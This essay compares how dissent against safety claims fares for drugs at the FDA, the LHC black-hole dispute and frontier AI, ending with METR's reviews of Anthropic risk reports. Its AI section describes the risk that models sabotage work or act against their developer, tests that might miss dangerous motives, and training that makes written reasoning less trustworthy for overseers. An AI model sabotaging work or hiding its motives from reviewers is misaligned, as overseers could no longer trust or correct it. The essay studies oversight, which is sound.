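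The Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined which patients had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or a death that counted, and confirmed the original findings. The FDA's advisers generally thought that Duke had done the work properly, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA lifts some restrictions on diabetes drug Avandia*. In November 2013 the FDA lifted the main restrictions because the new results did not confirm the 2007 signal, as the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) reports. The agency still acknowledged some scientific uncertainty. The last special controls ended in December 2015.

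### What later data showed

In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020), a team led by Joshua Wallach of Yale used individual patient records from 33 trials, which Nissen and Wolski did not have. The team estimated a smaller effect on heart attacks than Nissen and Wolski had.

| Analysis | Data | Relative increase in heart attacks | 95 per cent interval |
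|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | 42 trials | 43% | 3% to 98% |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2010 | 56 trials | 28% to 39%, depending on method | – |
| Wallach's team, patient records | 33 trials | 17% | −8% to 51% |
| Wallach's team, all data | 136 trials | 9% | −12% to 35% |

The last interval excludes the 43 per cent increase in heart attacks that Nissen and Wolski first estimated, but not a smaller one. The evidence on heart failure was much clearer. The odds ratio in the patient records was 1.54, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.09, and RECORD's interim results had shown the same danger in 2007. The objectors were therefore right that rosiglitazone could harm the heart, but any increase in heart attacks, the harm that made the drug notorious, was probably smaller than they had estimated.

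The work behind these figures also contained errors. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021), in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*, explain that readers questioned their death counts and that they then found undercounts in four trials. They could not rerun the analysis because their access to GSK's data had expired. For one trial, GSK's documents gave both 48 and 96 deaths, apparently because one count excluded deaths long after treatment. Wallach and colleagues thought their main conclusions still held. Later evidence can settle a dispute only if outsiders can check it, and a company that controls the records can make checking difficult even if it hides nothing.

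### Was it reasonable to restrict the drug?

Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, wrote in 2010 that the evidence of harm from Avandia was "not robust or consistent". She still restricted the drug until better evidence of its safety became available, which in effect moved the burden of proof back to GSK. Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve* quotes her reason, which was that several signals of harm came from different kinds of data and no reliable evidence refuted them.

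Restricting rosiglitazone in 2010 was sensible, mainly because patients had alternatives. Suppose that keeping the drug freely available would cause two extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients if the objection was right, and that switching patients unnecessarily would do harm equivalent to one heart attack per 10,000. The first loss is 20 times the second, so restriction has the lower expected loss if the objection has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being right. Few people could have put the chance that low in 2010. The figure for switching is invented, but the conclusion would hold with a much larger one. If the harm were equivalent to one heart attack per 1,000 patients, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

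The restriction was not a mistake just because the signal later faded. The EMA's stricter decision was not clearly wrong either, since the same reasoning supports suspension if nearly every patient can use another treatment.

The decision to halt TIDE is harder to judge, because the trial could have settled the dispute. The FDA could hardly ask patients to take a drug it had just restricted when a similar one appeared safer. But without TIDE, it had to rely on a re-examination of an older trial. Duke could correct misclassified heart attacks, but could not remove the effects of patients and doctors knowing who took which drug, or recover events that nobody had recorded.

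The dispute also contributed to stricter rules that required makers of new diabetes medicines to run large heart safety trials. In 2015, according to AJMC, one of these trials unexpectedly showed that a newer class of drugs helps prevent heart failure. An objection can have useful results even if its central estimate is too high.

### Eteplirsen: the reviewers who lost

In the rosiglitazone dispute, outsiders warned about a drug already on sale. The eteplirsen dispute took place inside the FDA before approval, and most of the people assigned to review the drug objected.

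Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Their muscles waste away because they make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Sarepta Therapeutics' drug eteplirsen makes cells skip exon 51, a section of the faulty gene, so that some patients can produce a shortened form of dystrophin.

Sarepta's main evidence came from a trial that compared the progress of 12 patients with that of earlier patients who had not taken the drug. This method is weak when the disease advances at different speeds in different boys. An advisory committee voted against the drug in April 2016. FDA official Robert Temple had told the meeting that the agency sometimes relies on historical comparisons, particularly for rare and fatal diseases with a predictable course, according to RAPS (2016).

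Woodcock nevertheless decided to grant accelerated approval. This route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug's effect on an early sign, such as a protein level, is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company normally has to confirm the benefit afterwards, so accelerated approval is a kind of staged licence. The dispute was about whether eteplirsen produced enough dystrophin to make a benefit likely.

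Ellis Unger, who headed the office above the neurology reviewers, appealed on 18 July 2016 in a 27-page document, *Agency Scientific Dispute*. Unger wrote that the neurology, statistics and clinical pharmacology reviewers and the two offices above the neurology team thought Sarepta had not shown that the drug worked at the dose studied. CQ Roll Call reports that Unger also complained that Woodcock had decided before reviewing all the evidence. Unger feared a precedent for approving rare-disease drugs on one official's opinion alone.

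Woodcock argued that the reviewers had set an unreasonable threshold for how much dystrophin would be useful. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen* lists the reasons for flexibility, including a fatal childhood disease, no available treatment, very few eligible patients and a drug that had been relatively safe so far. Outside specialists in Duchenne also wrote to the FDA that July to express concern about the delay.

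On 8 August, the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, sent the commissioner a report, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*. Members of the review board worried that Woodcock had taken Sarepta's finances into account. She had warned that the company might run short of money without approval. The company's finances are relevant to whether anyone would finish developing the drug, but they are not evidence that it works.

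The commissioner, Robert Califf, let the decision stand. BioPharma Dive reports that he found Woodcock had not given in to pressure from patients or the public, and that he thought it would be wrong for a political appointee to change the decision. In the same memo, he called for a published study of the drug to be corrected or retracted because of its scientific deficiencies, according to BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*. The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016.

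Califf's restraint protected the decision from politics, but it also meant that Unger's appeal did not get a fresh judgement on the science. If the commissioner defers to the official whose decision is under appeal, the appeal can check little beyond that official's conduct. It did at least produce a detailed public record, so outsiders know what each side argued.

Woodcock's two decisions are less contradictory than they look, because in both cases the evidence was weak and she chose what seemed the less harmful error. Diabetes patients could take other drugs, while boys with Duchenne had no alternative. But this comparison leaves out a drawback of approving eteplirsen, which is that few families will want to join a placebo-controlled trial once they can get the drug. RAPS noted before the approval that it was unclear whether Sarepta would ever run such a trial if the FDA approved the drug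 early.

### What the follow-up trials showed

For eteplirsen itself, the FDA required only a study of whether higher doses work better, not whether the drug slows the disease (BioPharma Dive, 2025). In a later study listed in the EU Clinical Trials Register, 79 patients received the drug for 96 weeks, but patients were not randomly assigned and everyone knew who received treatment. Neither design could resolve Unger's main question.

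The best evidence comes from Sarepta's golodirsen and casimersen, which work in the same way as eteplirsen but skip different exons. The FDA gave golodirsen accelerated approval in 2019 and casimersen in 2021. Their confirmatory trial, ESSENCE, randomly assigned 225 boys aged 6 to 13 to one of the drugs or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors who received which, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025).

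In November 2025 Sarepta announced that ESSENCE had missed its main goal of improving how fast boys climbed four steps. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* (2025) notes that the company had switched to that goal less than a year earlier, replacing the original measure of how far patients could walk in six minutes.

The result supports the reviewers' doubt that a little extra dystrophin would lead to a visible benefit. It does not prove that eteplirsen fails, because the trial did not include eteplirsen, and a small benefit could be hard to detect in a disease that progresses so variably. But nine years after eteplirsen's approval, Sarepta had not shown in a controlled trial that any of the three drugs helped patients move better.

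Sarepta applied for full approval of golodirsen and casimersen anyway, citing ESSENCE and data from patients in ordinary care. The FDA accepted the applications and was still reviewing them when Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported its results in August. If the FDA rejects them, it could remove both drugs from the market, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure*. Accelerated approval is supposed to be provisional, but the reviewers' objection has not yet affected whether these drugs can be sold.

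### How often does dissent prove right?

No study appears to have tracked whether recorded dissent was followed by warnings, withdrawals or failed confirmatory trials. The two cases above cannot substitute for such a study, because both became famous for being unusually bitter.

In the closest study, *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) read the published reviews of all 174 new drugs the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one internal disagreement for 42 of them (24 per cent). Most disagreements were about warnings, follow-up studies or the wording of the label. For 12 drugs (7 per cent), someone disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all. These included ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, and flibanserin, for low sexual desire in women. MacGregor and colleagues did not check what happened to the drugs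 later, and they could not count unrecorded disagreements.

The objections sometimes had an effect. The FDA attached a follow-up study or a special risk programme to 11 of the 12 disputed approvals. But without figures for undisputed drugs, we cannot tell how many of these conditions were due to the dissent.

Daval and colleagues found that of 60 new drugs whose advisory committees had voted against approval, the FDA had approved 20 by November 2022, typically about two years after the vote. Some companies will have produced better data in the meantime, so not all of these approvals show the FDA overruling its advisers. The study is also a poor guide to lone dissenters because it covered majority votes, and it did not track the drugs' safety after approval.

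The withdrawal rate for new drugs in general offers a rough comparison. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn, or 4.2 per cent. At that rate, 12 disputed drugs would produce about half a withdrawal. Even if disputed drugs were three times as likely to be withdrawn, there would be a one in five chance of seeing no withdrawals among the 12. Researchers would need more than 200 disputed approvals to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubled withdrawal rate. The FDA recorded 12 in five years, so collecting that many would take about 90 years.

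Serious new warnings are more common than withdrawals, so a study of warnings could be much smaller, but it would be biased in two ways. Researchers can test only the objections that regulators overruled, because a drug that never goes on sale has no safety record. Regulators also watch disputed drugs more closely, as the conditions on 11 of the 12 suggest, so they would find more problems even if those drugs were no more dangerous.

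A better study would check whether the particular harm or failure each objection predicted had occurred. The EMA's signed statements would suit this well because they give the dissenters' reasons. The FDA's record may become less useful. MacGregor and colleagues warned that the agency was replacing separate reviews by each discipline with a single integrated review, which might no longer show who had disagreed.

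## The particle collider and the objection that it could destroy the Earth

In 2008 a few scientists and campaigners warned that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could destroy the Earth. When a medicine proves dangerous, a regulator can withdraw it and researchers can count the patients it harmed, but neither would be possible after a disaster of this kind. The European physics laboratory CERN had built the LHC in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the border between France and Switzerland. It makes protons collide head-on at a design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), seven times as much as its nearest rival.

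CERN was the developer and, in practice, also the licensing body. A council of member states governs CERN, and no outside regulator had to approve the collider. CERN's own safety report served as the safety case.

### How a collider might make a black hole

A black hole's gravity is so strong that nothing that comes too close can escape. Physicists long thought colliders far too weak to make one. But in 2001, some showed that the LHC might make one if space has hidden extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger over very short distances. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson traces how the safety argument changed in response.

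CERN's first answer, in 2003, was that any such black hole would evaporate at once by giving off particles, a process known as Hawking radiation. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gives a general reason to expect this. In quantum physics, a heavy object breaks up into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles. The black hole should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But in 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned how well physicists had established Hawking radiation. In 2007 he still thought the effect was "almost certainly right", despite what he called its shaky derivation.

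If black holes did not evaporate, the danger would depend on how fast they grew. A new black hole would be so much smaller than an atom that it would drift through solid rock and absorb only the particles it ran into. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that it could still destroy the Earth in little more than five years. Two journals rejected his paper. The gravity researcher Hermann Nicolai examined the argument at CERN's request and found it invalid and internally inconsistent.

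### The cosmic-ray argument and the gap in it

CERN's second answer was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Particles from space, called cosmic rays, have struck the Earth for billions of years, some at energies well above the LHC's. The safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), concluded that such collisions cannot be dangerous because the Earth, the Sun and other bodies have survived them.

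The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, because collisions in the LHC and collisions with cosmic rays leave their products moving at different speeds. In the LHC, the momentum of one proton largely cancels that of the other, so a black hole might end up slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, and the product keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. If that black hole had an electric charge, ordinary matter would slow it down. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop much heavier ones. A neutral black hole would pass through both, so the survival of the Earth and Sun is no evidence that neutral black holes are harmless.

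Giddings and Mangano doubted that stable, neutral black holes could exist, because the process that would remove a black hole's charge depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. They nevertheless assumed that such black holes exist and calculated how fast one would grow inside the Earth. The result depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its familiar form to a stronger one. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would not grow to a noticeable size during the Sun's lifetime. If the distance is greater, it might, and the shortest time they found was 300,000 years, according to Johnson.

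To rule out these faster cases, they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compressed remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop a neutral black hole. If a cosmic ray made a black hole there, it would stay inside and consume the star, yet astronomers see such stars that are more than a billion years old. This excluded stable black holes if gravity changes at any distance above about 15 ångströms. The two results overlap between 15 and 200 ångströms, so together they cover every case.

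Strong magnetic fields can drain the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so only some dead stars could support the argument. Johnson reports that it relied mainly on eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field, and that the data for five of them came from a single paper. However, Giddings and Mangano chose pessimistic assumptions throughout, taking the fastest possible growth for a black hole in the Earth and the slowest for one in a star.

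Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, published the most careful objection in August 2008. He first argued that under another model of black holes, a black hole might grow quickly and release as much energy each second as 12 million tonnes of TNT, and that this was consistent with white dwarfs surviving. Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks that Plaga had used a formula inconsistently. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, who had developed the model, later published a paper with a colleague that argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga also argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through white dwarfs. Johnson found no reply to this second argument. Plaga asked CERN only to raise the LHC's energy in steps, not to abandon the collider.

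John Ellis of CERN told colleagues that switching on the LHC would end the argument. It could not have, because a black hole might take hundreds of thousands of years to do visible damage. The LHC reached 13 TeV in 2015, and the Earth's survival since then is strong evidence against Rössler's estimate but very weak evidence against slower growth. The main evidence against slower growth is still the astrophysical argument, which physicists have to redo for more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, redid it for a proposed 100 TeV collider, again using white dwarfs and neutron stars.

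### Who reviewed the safety case

Five physicists working in CERN's Theory Division wrote its 2008 safety report. One of them, Igor Tkachev, had a permanent post in Moscow, according to the German edition by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues. The report relied on a paper that another of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, had written with Steven Giddings of the University of California. CERN had already granted Giddings a visiting position, which he took up in 2009. CERN published the report and the paper only after its Scientific Policy Committee had endorsed the report.

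Johnson compares CERN's safety review with a drug company asking five employees to assess a new medicine, using research by another employee and a future visitor. Regulators would not accept such an assessment. Johnson also shows that each level of CERN's review stated the conclusion more strongly. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance", the safety report found "no conceivable danger", and the committee excluded any possibility of danger. But Johnson is wrong to fault the committee for citing the Sun as evidence, because Giddings and Mangano do rely on it for charged black holes.

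Defenders of the LHC answered that physicists live on the Earth too and love their children. That makes deliberate recklessness very unlikely, but physicists may still accept a small risk that other people would reject. An earlier American collider, at Brookhaven on Long Island, provides some evidence of this. Four physicists, three of whom planned to do experiments there, calculated that on one set of assumptions the chance of catastrophe was below one in 5,000, and described this as a comfortable margin. After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out the problems with their reasoning, they recalculated the limit as one in 50,000 and withdrew their judgement about what was acceptable. Both figures were upper limits, not estimates of the actual risk, but few people outside physics would have found the first one comfortable.

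Conflicts of interest are most worrying where physicists choose the risk criterion. They matter less for the calculations, which others can check, and for the white dwarf data, which astronomers collected with no reason to expect their use in judging a collider. The American and British physics societies backed the report. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to debate its risks well in advance, using risk limits agreed beforehand. Francesco Calogero, another physicist, proposed that one team assess the risk as objectively as possible while a second tries to prove the experiment dangerous. Either process would have cost very little compared with the LHC.

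### The lawsuits

CERN has legal immunity in its host countries, and a Swiss court dismissed one case for that reason. Objectors elsewhere had to sue a government that supported the project.

Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in Hawaii in March 2008 (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). They feared that the LHC might produce black holes, or hypothetical strangelets and magnetic monopoles that might set off runaway reactions. Their case depended on a US law requiring an environmental study before any major federal action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN, so the LHC was not a major federal action.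 The judge acknowledged a disagreement among scientists that was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in August 2010. Like the lower court, it did not examine the physics. *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) held that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone standing to sue, and added that an order against the US government would not have stopped CERN anyway.

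A woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked the German courts to make the government use its CERN membership to limit the collider's energy. She feared that the planet could be destroyed in less than five years. The lower courts refused, and the Federal Constitutional Court did too in February 2010 (BVerfG, 2010). Its decision is the most useful of these rulings because it explains what a complainant must show when the feared harm is total.

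The court accepted that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. A catastrophe on an apocalyptic scale must be practically excluded. If experts are seriously discussing a comprehensible way it could happen, or cannot fully rule one out, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the activity itself.

But before any of this applies, the complainant must give a coherent account of the danger, no matter how large the feared harm is. The account must answer existing attempts to refute it at an adequate technical level. It cannot depend on supporting ideas that contradict well-tested knowledge, or on a chain of events invented for the occasion that nobody can check independently. Citing isolated warnings, expressing a general distrust of physics or demanding that the state disprove the claim is not enough. The complainant had relied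 on ideas that, as she said herself, nobody had published or worked out in theory. A news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), quotes the court's finding that she had offered no "coherent account of how her fears would come about".

This is a sensible admissibility test. An objector need not show that disaster is likely but must describe a mechanism that others can examine. Otherwise, as the BVerfG noted, anyone could stop any experiment by tailoring a warning to it. Plaga's paper, which addressed a published safety argument in detail, would have come much closer to passing than the complaint did.

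The decision is weaker on the duty to investigate. German authorities must consider every defensible scientific view, and the complainant argued that the government had adopted the majority's assessment without examining it. The court left that assessment to the government. A later German ruling found a hazard "impossible" in view of CERN's own safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. When a court defers to a government that relies on the developer, there may never be an independent check.

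### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. In their example, the report's figure is 10⁻⁹, the chance that the argument is flawed is 10⁻³, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 10⁻³. This gives

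P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. With a world population of 6.5 billion at the time, expected deaths rise from about 6.5 to 6,500.

A smaller probability in the report would barely change the result. Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to Johnson's later *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Putting 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula in place of 10⁻⁹ still gives about 10⁻⁶.

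Putting the chance of a serious flaw at one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper faced the same scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physics may be more reliable, but long arguments offer many chances for error. One safety paper for the Brookhaven collider needed about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one.

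Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. In the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, physicists understood the theory but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues gave an example for the LHC in which society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths. The probability that the argument is flawed and a disaster occurs must then stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted further analysis before CERN relied on its report.

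They were probably too severe on this point, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The Brookhaven safety case had overlooked that nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, which makes our survival weaker evidence of safety. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake five years after the collider started running, and their corrected risk was still below 10⁻¹² a year. A disaster at the LHC would also require several unlikely things at once. Black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and stay in the Earth, and the calculations about dead stars would have to be wrong.

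The best remedy is to rely on more than one independent argument. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the example drops to 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments in this way. However, those arguments are not fully independent because the same two people assembled them, so having someone else repeat the work would still have been valuable.

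### Why the formula does not support every objection

The formula limits how much confidence any single argument can provide. But an objector who merely says that physicists have been wrong before adds little, because the chance of a flaw already includes that possibility. A new objection changes the result only if it identifies a likely flaw or shows how disaster would follow from one. The objector's own argument may also be flawed, and usually fewer people have checked it.

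Ord and colleagues considered the complaint that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove it won't destroy the world. They answered that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two expected losses cancel out.

The same difficulty arises when licensing bodies compare expected losses. The greater the loss from wrongly going ahead, the less probable an objection has to be to justify holding back. As that loss grows without limit, the required probability falls toward zero, and anyone could stop a project by alleging a large enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking warnings about AI seriously, replies that the problem does not arise for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far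 from tiny, but this reply does not work for the LHC, where the claimed probabilities are tiny.

Developers can also appeal to the risk of extinction. Stephen Hawking said that the LHC was vital if humanity was not to "stultify and eventually die out". If both running the machine and stopping it might lead to extinction, the size of the loss no longer favours either side, and the decision depends on which account has the better-supported mechanism. Comparing expected losses makes no sense without a coherent account, so the BVerfG's demand for one does more than keep weak cases out of court.

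### Judging the scientists instead of the physics

Johnson thought that judges should be able to stop an experiment without deciding who is right about black holes. As a precedent he cited a 1946 case in which a railway sought to stop a mine from removing the pillars that held up a hillside. An appeal court sided with the railway, although the trial judge had thought a fatal landslide improbable. Johnson proposed four inquiries into how likely the experts are to be mistaken:

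- whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly
- how much room the work leaves for mistakes in data, assumptions and calculations
- whether group loyalty or wishful thinking could have hidden a danger
- whether the assessors stood to gain from a favourable answer

Judges are used to such questions. They could order CERN to hand over documents and could question its physicists under oath about private doubts. Johnson's provisional assessment was unfavourable to CERN, although he thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC. He stressed that the main safety argument had changed twice in nine years, and that Ellis had called critics "nuts".

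The American appeal judges held that a speculative fear was not an injury, however badly the developer had behaved. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court followed the rule from German nuclear cases that judges do not settle scientific controversies, and added that research always carries some irreducible uncertainty. But it required the government to assess the risk properly, so a judge could still ask Johnson's questions about how the government had done so.

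The inquiries themselves would also make nearly every large experiment look suspicious, because frontier research always uses new theory and most people who understand it have a stake in it. Changing an argument does not necessarily weaken it. Johnson says that CERN abandoned the evaporation argument, but evaporation is still the expected outcome in both 2008 documents. Giddings and Mangano added a second safety argument in case black holes do not evaporate. Judges would also have to apply the same tests to the objectors, and Rössler's unpublished calculation would do much worse than CERN's report.

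Johnson's inquiries can show that a safety case needs an independent check, but they reveal very little about whether a disaster would happen. They are better grounds for ordering a review by outside experts than for banning an experiment. CERN spent about a year repairing the LHC after an electrical fault in September 2008, and a court could have required a review of Plaga's unanswered argument during that time without delaying the first collisions.

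## Frontier AI: who can object today, and what happens to the objection

Frontier AI developers mostly judge the safety of their own models, as CERN did with its collider. They decide whether a model is safe enough to use and release, under frameworks they wrote themselves. Public bodies can demand information or impose penalties, but as of December 2026 no licensing body in the European Union or the United States has to approve a frontier model before the developer uses or releases it. China comes closest to requiring a licence. Companies there must register a generative AI service with the internet regulator before opening it to the public, though the regulator mainly checks the content the service produces.

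An expert who thinks a developer's safety claim is wrong therefore has to persuade the developer, or persuade a public body to step in.

### How one developer decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They send their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The report needs the approval of the board and the Trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers would impose much of the risk anyway.

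An employee's objection can reach the top of the company this way, but nobody has to answer it in writing, unlike at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where managers must. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, though a risk rating that an employee thinks is too low is not necessarily a breach. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

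The policy requires external review only when two conditions hold. The first is that Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research, for example because the model could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost. The second is that the public version of the risk report leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. So if an outside expert believes that a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic disagrees, no review is required, although an independent reviewer would be particularly useful in that dispute. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases since April 2026. It had not done so for the August 2026 risk report when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) appeared.

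In that report Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Senior people had argued for each rating. Their disagreement is public because Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages and documents, asked it to review the draft, and published the review. A model reviewing its maker's claims about similar models has an obvious conflict of interest, which the review acknowledged at the start. Even so, Anthropic disclosed more about its internal disagreement than the Swedish regulator SSM did about Björn Dverstorp's memorandum on the copper canister.

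### METR's review of the 2025 risk report

The best-documented outside challenge to a developer's risk assessment began in August 2025. Anthropic had drafted a report on whether two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might sabotage work in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, and had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the draft. The report and METR's review both came out on 28 October.

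*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) resembles a safety case but has no risk criterion. It describes the existing risk and does not claim that this risk meets a level fixed in advance. An objection could therefore make readers less confident in the conclusion, but nobody could use it to show that the risk exceeded a limit.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access its staff received. Anthropic gave them the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, sample data from its tests and answers to follow-up questions. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had shared everything its researchers would consider essential. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it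 published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

One of METR's questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Reviewers use that reasoning as evidence of what a model is trying to do, and training pressure can make it less trustworthy. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An expert who had seen only the public version would have been unlikely to discover the mistake.

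An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, so the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. The main remaining disagreement was an undercutting challenge. METR thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would have revealed dangerous motives, but did not claim that the models had any. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the models' abilities were so limited.

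Anthropic had the right to check METR's review for confidential information before publication, but made no changes. Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with the criticism but did not endorse every concern, and that they chose to publish without waiting for a consensus. Nobody ruled on the remaining disputes. Customers were already using both models, so their release did not depend on the outcome. METR improved the risk report but had no say in whether Anthropic could deploy the models.

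### Later reviews

METR next disputed Anthropic's evidence rather than its conclusion. In a February 2026 risk report, the company said there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who had to say whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1 per cent.

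Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four agreed that the chance was below 50 per cent. The fifth never answered directly, yet the risk report stated that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR pointed out the miscount, and Anthropic agreed to correct it. METR also worried that contacting only the employees with worrying answers could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

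METR accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence beyond the company's own, such as METR's tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone. A licensing body that placed the burden of proof on the developer could have sent this safety case back even if it agreed with the conclusion.

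METR (2026) published its original review alongside a version that accounted for the expected corrections, and recommended the original to readers. It had also published two versions of a review in March (METR, 2026). This is good practice, because otherwise a successful objection disappears from the record once the developer fixes the problem.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February report. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic did not use its veto in either case and removed nothing from either review.

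METR had much more access for a second review of the August report, and this time it disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 12 weeks after the risk report and 16 weeks after the date the assessment was based on, which is late for a warning to a company that releases models every few months.

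Most of the evidence behind METR's view is also secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, omits a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, which is better than removing it without saying so. But other experts cannot assess the dispute for themselves, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

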